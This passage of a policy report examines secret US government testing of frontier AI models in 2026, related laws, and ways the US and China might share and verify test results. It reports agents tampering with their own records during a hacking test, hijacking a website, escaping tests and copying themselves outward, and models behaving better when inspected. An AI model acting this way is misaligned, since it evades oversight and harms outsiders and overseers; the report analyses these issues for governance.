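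Those reports rest on unnamed sources. According to the Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. Some officials saw it as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more say over model evaluation. They thought the instruction had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together.

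The sources also said that White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the material without explanation. Outsiders could see that the page was gone, but the claim that the White House ordered its removal relies on the same unnamed sources.

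The July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would fit an informal rule that allows publication of some findings about foreign models and holds back the rest, but officials have published no such rule. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to publish findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models "as appropriate". Khanna noted this in his August letter about the absence of those findings and asked for an explanation by 1 September. In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

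### Directors, money and an informal line to the White House

CAISI lost two directors in four months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and left in July. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* described Fall's departure as a resignation and reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson had confirmed he was leaving. But Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced out both men. Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

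CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. In 2026 it also received $5 million, half of a loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the resulting $15 million. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

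Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the cards left out, because developers decide what goes into them. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing models as before.

The November report that staff answer informally to a White House office comes from two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect people still at the centre. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about it. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. Both could happen. But because the arrangement is informal, outsiders do not know who can hold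 back a report or on what grounds. If a published order set this out, Congress could ask the person responsible to explain.

### What Congress and a lawsuit have obtained

On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration to ask how it decides that a model is too dangerous (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked about the standards, the legal authority, the role of outside experts and companies' chance to rebut a finding. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, the point in dispute when the government ordered restrictions on Fable 5. The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They named misalignment as a risk to mitigate, alongside misuse by adversaries and criminals.

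The next day officials went through a draft of the testing framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

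Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group sued on 1 September because the administration had described the framework only in general terms. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, defended the secrecy by saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean that officials would broadcast them.

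On 30 October the government refused to release anything, although the two sides had struck an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary on a small news site, counts 30 records with 60 pages in all. They are:

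- a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model"

Judging from this list, officials were apparently treating at least one model as covered, which they had not announced. But the earliest message predates the framework by five weeks, so they may have used the term loosely for models already under restriction, such as Mythos 5. The government also claims the national-security exemption for the framework itself, not only for the tests. Officials had discussed a draft with company representatives, so those people either held clearances or saw less than the full text.

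Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal. A judge could examine the documents in private and order the release of any parts that the government has no good reason to withhold. The House Science Committee, which oversees NIST and can issue subpoenas, could also require CAISI's leaders to explain the halt under oath, though it has less authority over the NSA. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that Democrats will control the committee after the November elections, and that Zoe Lofgren, who is set to lead it, lists AI among her legislative priorities.

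### What a regulator needs from a test

A regulator that restricts a product has to defend the decision to the company and often to a court. It therefore needs a stated method, a score that other testers can reproduce, and a way for the company to challenge the result.

The test method includes the tasks, the model's tools, the number of attempts and the rule for passing. For agents, it also has to cover each step, not just the final result, as Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press.

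The reproducibility of a test result depends on the threshold for calling a model dangerous. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it completes a simulated attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts. A model that truly succeeds 30% of the time will meet that threshold in about 62% of such tests and miss it in the other 38%. Two careful laboratories would therefore disagree about it almost half the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.47). A regulator that knows the threshold can order more attempts or treat results near it as undecided. If it knows only that the model met the threshold, it can't tell a clear result from a borderline one.

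The right of challenge depends on the other two requirements. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, argues that a developer cannot meaningfully contest a decision it does not understand. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she proposes that the government explain its evidence and reasoning in writing, with narrow redactions, state how the restriction can be lifted, and allow an appeal to a different authority. She also wants release to be allowed by default when a review runs out of time, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their grounds.

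Executive Order 14409 does not require public criteria, an unclassified summary of outcomes, outside review or a way to dispute a designation, as Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out. Cleared testers may well be able to reproduce the NSA's scores, and a developer may learn its own score. But a state attorney general or a foreign regulator without access to the method could not rely on the score in a case, and a smaller developer could not work out in advance whether its next model would qualify for designation.

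When a test finding leads officials to restrict a model, the company has as much need to contest it as it would under a licensing law. Officials already help decide which organisations get early access to a model, and in June they used export controls to take one off the market. Defenders of the order can argue that it need not provide a regulator's procedures because it creates no regulation, but that would be convincing only if the results had no consequences.

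### What could pass out of a classified test

Agencies could release something useful without disclosing the tests. The least revealing option is a yes-or-no finding, for example that a named model is a covered frontier model. Banks and hospitals would know to patch quickly, and adversaries would learn little, since developers often announce such ratings themselves, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber. But after findings on many models, adversaries could work out roughly where the threshold lies. The public also couldn't tell whether a model without a finding had passed the test or never taken it.

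An unclassified summary could cover all the tests in a year. De Mooy asks for the number of models reviewed, how long each review took and the outcomes, plus prompt notice and a stated basis when a review ends in a restriction. A report that agencies examined nine models, released seven without conditions and delayed two would reveal no exploits. With review times included, it would let Congress see whether one company's models always took longer than another's.

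Members of Congress can also hear the details in a closed briefing without applying for security clearances, though their staff need them. But members usually can't tell anyone what they heard. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He could not explain further, and the public learned of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records only from a leak two years later. A briefing can lead to a change in the law or the budget, but it doesn't help a company or a voter judge a particular result.

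An inspector general's certificate would do more to address suspicions of favouritism. Inspectors general investigate an agency from within but also report to Congress. One could read the classified records and certify that every model received the same number of attempts and the same token budget. The certificate would not show that the threshold was sensible. Its credibility would also depend on the inspector's independence, and Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025.

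These options suit misuse results better than misalignment results. A finding that a model can break into a company network is useful by itself, because the model has that ability wherever it is used. It is much less useful to know only that a model passed an alignment test. In AISI's simulations, one added sentence prevented most of Astra's worst attacks, so a pass under one wording is little evidence of a pass under another. A summary of misalignment results would need to include the test conditions to be of much use, and it would usually contain nothing that officials need to classify.

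### Laws that might use the results

Several laws already require developers to assess severe risks, and every law in the table names loss of control in some form. In this respect, these laws go further than the federal testing order.

| Text | Status | Loss of control | Confidential or federal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes. A model "evading the control" of its developer or user is a catastrophic risk | Developers may redact public documents for national security. Incident reports are exempt from the public-records law |
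| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, in terms close to California's | Similar to California's |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Published in July 2025; a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act | Yes, as one of four named systemic risks | Companies report to the EU's AI Office and may redact what national-security law requires |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced in September 2025; not law | Yes, with a detailed definition | The Energy Department would run classified tests and give developers formal reports |

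SB 53 comes closest to covering the incidents of summer 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency-services office, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The definition excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it and requires that the behaviour show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records in July during a hacking test, which was not designed to elicit deception, so the exclusion may not apply. It is harder to say whether the tampering showed enough added risk. The reports are confidential, so the public could not check whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027 the office must publish yearly totals without names.

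California's SB 53 also creates a problem for a developer with a secret test result, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the NSA tells a company, under classification, that its model has passed the threshold, the company can't put this in its public report, but leaving it out may mislead readers. The law's permission to redact for national security helps, though the developer must still describe the kind of material it removed, as far as the reason for removal allows. No court has yet decided how much a company must reveal about a classified result. The state may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict, but this does not cover federal test scores.

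The EU code calls most directly for evidence of misalignment. Its list of what can make a model dangerous includes not only capabilities but also propensities, such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed. Developers that signed the code must evaluate these and send the AI Office a report. They could put an unclassified CAISI result straight into that report, but a classified American result would be of little help because they might have to redact it.

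The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make misalignment part of compulsory federal testing. It defines loss of control to include a model that departs from its instructions, pursues goals its operators did not intend or undermines oversight and shutdown. Developers could not deploy an advanced system without taking part in the Energy Department's programme, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The department's laboratories have secure computers and staff with security clearances. But the bill would make classified testing the norm even for loss of control, where secrecy is least needed, and the public would depend on whatever the department chose to release.

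Other proposals would strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. The bill cannot go higher because a House rule holds it to a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which cost it the support of most Democrats.

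Any bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. The summer's incidents have widened support for legislation. Ten House members from both parties wrote in September that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by developers, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The White House Accord's auditors, who report to company boards, would do little to change that.

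### Export controls as a precedent

U.S. export control officials have long assessed in secret what a foreign military could do with a product, then published a threshold, such as an encryption key length or a level of chip performance, that exporters can compare their products with. De Mooy suggests the same arrangement for AI. Developers would use a public screen to learn whether to expect a review, and the benchmark behind it would stay classified.

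In the 1990s the government let companies export encryption freely only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits. Because the limit was public, outsiders could show how weak it was, which would have been much harder if the limit had been secret. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of university computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Critics argued that the rule left ordinary users exposed while foreign companies sold stronger products, and the government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

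Publishing a limit also allows companies to design products that fall just short of it. In October 2022 the government restricted sales to China of advanced chips that exceeded set levels of computing performance and data transfer. Nvidia soon offered the A800, a version of a restricted chip with a data-transfer rate below the limit. The government rewrote the rule a year later.

AI developers could do something similar. Several laws apply once training uses a set amount of computing power, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy warns that a developer can keep training just below that limit and then add skills cheaply. A published cyber score would track the danger more closely, but a developer can measure it only once the model exists. Either trigger would need regular revision, as the chip rule did.

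Officials can also bypass a published rule. In June, the department that publishes the export thresholds bypassed them with the letter that took Fable 5 offline. A public threshold for AI would make ordinary cases predictable, but Congress would have to limit such letters separately.

### Secrecy and publication for weapons and for misalignment

The case for keeping weapons results secret is strong where the details would help an attacker. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early testing gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. It also argues that there may be little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. That weakens the argument for keeping the framework secret. If the method is immature, outside researchers are among the people most likely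 to find its mistakes.

How much of a test result officials should publish depends largely on whether attackers already have the model. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and measure its hacking skills, so keeping CAISI's score secret would mainly disadvantage defenders. For an unreleased American model, secrecy matters less once companies have patched their systems, so a sensible rule would set a date when cyber results stop being secret. Nuclear results stay sensitive because the physics does not go out of date, so officials may never be able to publish more than a bare finding.

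Misalignment results help companies that use or develop AI agents but are of little use to criminals. If a company knows how often an agent goes beyond its permitted targets in simulated runs, it can decide whether to add a rule, restrict internet access or have someone check the logs before letting the agent run overnight. Other developers can look for the same fault, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Officials would need to withhold only the test scenarios when publishing these results.

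The strongest argument for keeping misalignment results private is that testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing headline may stop handing over its models, and the government would then learn less. Google's silence about its May breaches shows that companies do consider publicity. In Britain, however, AISI published unflattering results about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026, and the companies kept giving it access. It may help that AISI gives developers its findings before publication so they can respond in their own documents, as OpenAI did in Astra's system card. CAISI could do the same without new legislation if the White House let it publish.

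Publishing results could also backfire if officials treat a rough estimate as proof, since a rate of misbehaviour is easier to misread than a jailbreak. But outside experts can point out a misreading only if they can see the evidence, as they could with Amazon's report on Fable 5.

An adversary could exploit details about agents that work on military or intelligence networks. For those agents, officials could instead tell the armed services and intelligence committees how many unsanctioned actions occurred and what conditions led to them.

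## Whether the results can build confidence between countries

A foreign government cannot subpoena the NSA or sue for its records, and no American inspector general reports to it. It learns only what American officials choose to tell it about a secret test, and must decide whether to believe them. The Cold War powers had the same problem with troops and missiles, and they developed practices for dealing with it.

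### What a confidence-building measure asks of evidence

A confidence-building measure helps one state show another that it is not preparing an attack, or keeps an accident from being mistaken for one. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. A government that saw tanks gathering near its border could then check them against the announcement. An agreement signed in Stockholm in 1986 added inspections that the host could not refuse.

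The announcements were reassuring because the other side could check them. A claim that nobody can check may still be persuasive if faking it would harm whoever makes it. A company's admission that its agent broke into a stranger's computers is believable because few companies would invent one. A report that tests found no problems is less convincing, since a company or government would want to make it whether or not it was true.

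If the NSA told Beijing that a new American model had scored well below the threshold for a covered frontier model, Chinese officials would not know the tasks, the number of attempts or the threshold, and they could not run the model themselves. The NSA would have good reason to report a low score even if the model had scored high. A reported high score would be just as hard to interpret, because it could be a warning or a bluff. Chinese officials also have very little trust in the NSA because it spies on China.

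The same score might satisfy Britain. The NSA and GCHQ have shared intelligence since the 1940s, British testers can often examine the same model, and a false score would damage a partnership that the United States values. But trust between allies has limits. In 2003 the United States presented secret intelligence about Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council. Britain backed the case, France and Germany doubted it, and the weapons turned out not to exist.

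Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. She also thinks foreign businesses will hesitate to depend on models that can disappear overnight. She wrote this five days after the export order on Fable 5, which cut off foreign users without a published reason.

### What allies have learned by testing together

The closest cooperation has been between CAISI and UK AISI. Their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. In 2026 they evaluated Kimi K3 together, partly on AISI's simulated company network. Anyone can download that model, so a third country could run the public parts of the evaluation itself and compare scores. Judging by the published results, none of these joint tests measured what a model does unprompted.

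A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began work in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members have published three joint exercises.

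The November 2024 pilot tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on ordinary subjects such as general knowledge, mainly to find out whether testers in different countries could get comparable results. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how members documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected their scores. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and debugged the code together.

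Small differences in how a model is tested can cause distrust between governments. Leaving out one recommended prompt lowered CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2. If a Chinese laboratory had published the higher figure and CAISI the lower one, each side could have suspected the other of cheating. A shared record of prompts, tools and settings would let them find the cause of the difference.

In February 2025 the network tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise. It addressed a practical worry for most members, that a model might refuse a question in English but answer it in a language their citizens use, such as Korean or Swahili.

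The same three countries led the third exercise, published in July 2025, which tested agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The work on leaks came closest to misalignment, because an agent that reveals a customer's records during a routine task is acting against its operator's wishes, though it may do so only by mistake. The public descriptions of the three exercises do not list deception, sabotage or escape from human control as subjects.

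The public record shows the United States discussing methods with the network but not joining its later tests. AISI named nine participants in the third exercise, and the United States was not among them. The Australian account of the language exercise does not name it either. CAISI stayed in the network, however. It hosted the San Diego talks on automated evaluations, and NIST announced in February 2026 that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The members later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

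Executive Order 14409 probably made sharing harder for most of the network. Only four of the ten founding members belong to the Five Eyes. The NSA could share a score with Britain, Canada or Australia through existing secret channels, and might share it with other close allies by special arrangement, but Kenya would probably get nothing. The order also covers only hacking, so even the Five Eyes would learn about misaligned behaviour this way only if the NSA had gone beyond its instructions. CAISI was better placed to inform all the members, but by November it had reportedly stopped publishing.

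### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

China does not belong to the network, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret its exclusion in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's official contact with American testers depends on talks between the two governments, which started poorly. At their first AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, called the dialogue's outcomes modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

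Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks again.

In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Under that definition, a developer might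 decide not to report an agent that copied itself to a university's server.

A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warned that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States and suspect the NSA. The US government could send them the agent's internet addresses, when it started and when the company shut it down, which they could check against the hospital's logs.

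A spy agency could also falsely blame its own operation on a runaway AI agent. To rule that out, the investigators would want to know what the agent had been looking for. An agent searching for the answer to a hacking puzzle leaves different traces from one copying the medical records of party officials, though a careful spy could imitate the traces of the puzzle search.

Such incidents have already crossed borders. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters article, reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in spring 2026 and turned it into a message board for other agents. However, a government can use the channel to report only what it knows. OpenAI took ten days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents, and until then American officials would have had nothing useful to report.

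*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, calls this the main weakness of the deal. No American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government, and the White House Accord sets no deadlines for doing so. The Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. The recipient also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

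Officials have promised more since September. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

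No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its readout, China promised closer cooperation on AI in general, and neither government has announced an exchange of test methods or results. The promise about military decisions would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a strike or just approved the computer's recommendation.

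### Chinese testers and the risks they name

American testers who wanted to compare methods with a Chinese counterpart would have to choose among several. According to Delo, China has extensive rules for AI but no central body for AI safety. Oversight is divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the planning commission and other agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's newest model. The government has sent officials to the laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

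Chinese institutions also publish research on these risks. A group of universities and institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025, partly to engage with foreign testing institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has published tests of AI models for strategic deception and self-copying, and for helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The Cyberspace Administration warned in the summer of 2026 of "extreme AI loss of control risks", according to Chen, and has called for safety testing and for monitoring of what models do. The public statements of China's internet regulator therefore give more attention to misalignment than Executive Order 14409 does, but the regulator has not shown how its officials test for it. The Chinese side has also expressed concern about whether Washington regulates its most advanced models enough, and it cannot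 consult the American testing criteria to find out, because they are unpublished.

The United States and China already have one body of evidence in common, the International AI Safety Report. The report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Thirty governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated advisers for its first full edition, published in January 2025. It covers both malicious use and loss of control. Because it relies on published research, a scientist in Beijing can look up an experiment it cites and repeat it.

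Because of that openness, the report leaves out the secret tests. It comes out yearly, so it is of little help in judging a model released last month, and it summarises other people's experiments rather than testing models itself. If CAISI published a propensity test, Bengio's team could assess it alongside Chinese work on the same subject, which they could never do with an NSA score.

### Which results a government could share with a rival

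Weapons and cyber results are most important to keep secret from a rival, which could use them to plan attacks or to guess what the NSA can do. But evidence that an agent hides its actions from its operators need not reveal military plans. Chinese and American companies train models in broadly similar ways, so a rival's agents could well have the same fault.

Sharing such evidence doesn't require trust in the other government's intentions. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant described the talks as resting on mutual interest, not mutual trust. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange methods for testing, alignment and keeping models inside safe environments, without bargaining over them. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Each government would test its own models for its own reasons, whether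 or not the other did.

One reply is that misalignment results can still expose a model. A full transcript contains a lot of a model's output, which competitors can use to train their own models, a technique called distillation. In June 2026 Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help build Kimi K3. Transcripts of an agent that attacks outsiders may also contain working attack code.

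A government could share its test scenarios, the rates it found and an edited account of what happened while withholding the transcripts. The recipient could then run the scenarios on its own models, but it could not confirm the original rates without access to the same model. It would therefore gain a useful method more than proof of the sender's honesty.

Embarrassment is another obstacle, and a bigger one for Washington and Beijing than for London. Delo cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in a year and one from British developers. When AISI publishes a bad result, the company is usually foreign. American and Chinese officials would have to report faults in companies they are counting on to win an economic race.

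Governments would find it much easier to report on each other's companies than on their own. The US commerce secretary, for example, used CAISI's comparison of American models with DeepSeek's to promote American AI. The measurements may be sound, but they could easily look like advertising to a Chinese official. A government builds more confidence by disclosing a fault in one of its own models, because doing so goes against its interests.

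The most serious reply is that a rival may see warnings about misalignment as a pretext for holding it back. Most Chinese frontier models are open-weight, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure against open models as an attempt to limit China's competitiveness. In the weeks before the September talks, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries' models. American officials are suspicious too. According to Stan, Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

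These suspicions also weaken the argument that an admission is believable because it hurts the government making it. If Washington wanted Beijing to slow down, it might exaggerate how dangerous its own models had become. It would help if both governments agreed on test scenarios before either ran them, and used them on models from both countries. It would also help to keep the exchange of results separate from proposals to limit AI development. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to lead to some constraints on both countries' AI. If officials pursued that in the same meetings, each side would have an incentive to present its results in ways that favored the limits it wanted.

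### Checking a result without seeing the secrets

Nuclear inspectors have a version of this problem. They may want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but the radiation coming from it would reveal details of the design. Engineers devised the information barrier to answer the inspectors' question without showing them the measurement:

1. The host country places the closed container beside a detector.
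2. The detector records the radiation and passes the data to a computer sealed inside the same device.
3. The computer compares the data with criteria that both countries have agreed, such as a minimum amount of plutonium.
4. The device shows a green light or a red one, and deletes the data.

Both countries have to trust the device. They can design it together and build several copies, so that inspectors can choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into use.

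An AI version could seal a model and a secret cyber test in one computer and show only whether the model passed. Each result would reveal at most one bit of information, but rivals would still have to limit the number of results. If one side could choose which models to submit, each result could halve the range in which the passing threshold lay, so ten results could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size.

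Unlike plutonium, a model may behave better when inspectors are present. The host could also load a safer model than the one it uses. Inspectors could check for this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model in the box, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, with that of the model in service. This would require access to the computers that run the model in service, which an armed force would probably refuse. A misalignment result also means little without the test conditions, which a single light doesn't show. The method is therefore better suited to checking whether a model crosses a cyber-capability threshold than to testing its propensity to misbehave.

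Another approach lets outsiders analyse records they are not allowed to read. In March 2026 CAISI announced work on such methods with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the PySyft software. NIST's examples of its use were measuring AI's effects on productivity and on the workforce. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, described the approach as suitable where national security prevents people from sharing data, models or benchmarks. Neither NIST nor ExecutiveGov announced a test of misaligned behaviour.

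PulseAugur's *EleutherAI and OpenMined enable third-party LLM data safety evaluations*, a machine-written summary, outlines a demonstration on a model's training data. The same steps could apply to records of what agents did. Suppose an American company has 50,000 transcripts, and British testers want to know how often its agents left their permitted networks:

1. The company gives the testers invented transcripts in the same format as the real ones.
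2. The testers write a program that counts forbidden connections, and correct its errors on the invented transcripts.
3. The company reads the program to make sure that it returns only the totals.
4. The company runs the program on the real transcripts and sends back the result.

This protects the company's secrets well, but the testers have to trust that the company used the complete, genuine records. British testers might accept that from a company they work with regularly, while Chinese officials would want a further check.

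The company could, for example, publish a fingerprint of every transcript and a list of the runs it considered clean. Inspectors, perhaps from a third country, would then choose 30 of the listed runs at random and read their transcripts in a secure room. The fingerprints would stop the company from swapping a transcript after the inspectors had chosen. If 10% of the listed runs were not clean, the chance that the sample included none of them would be only about 4% (0.9³⁰). If 1% were not clean, that chance would be about 74%, and the inspectors would have to read about 300 transcripts to reduce it to 5%.

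Fingerprints do not help if the company forged the transcripts before publishing the fingerprints, so inspectors would also need other records, such as network logs, to compare with the transcripts. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced talks about such checks. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could start without the checks, because each country could try the other's methods on its own models and see whether they found anything.
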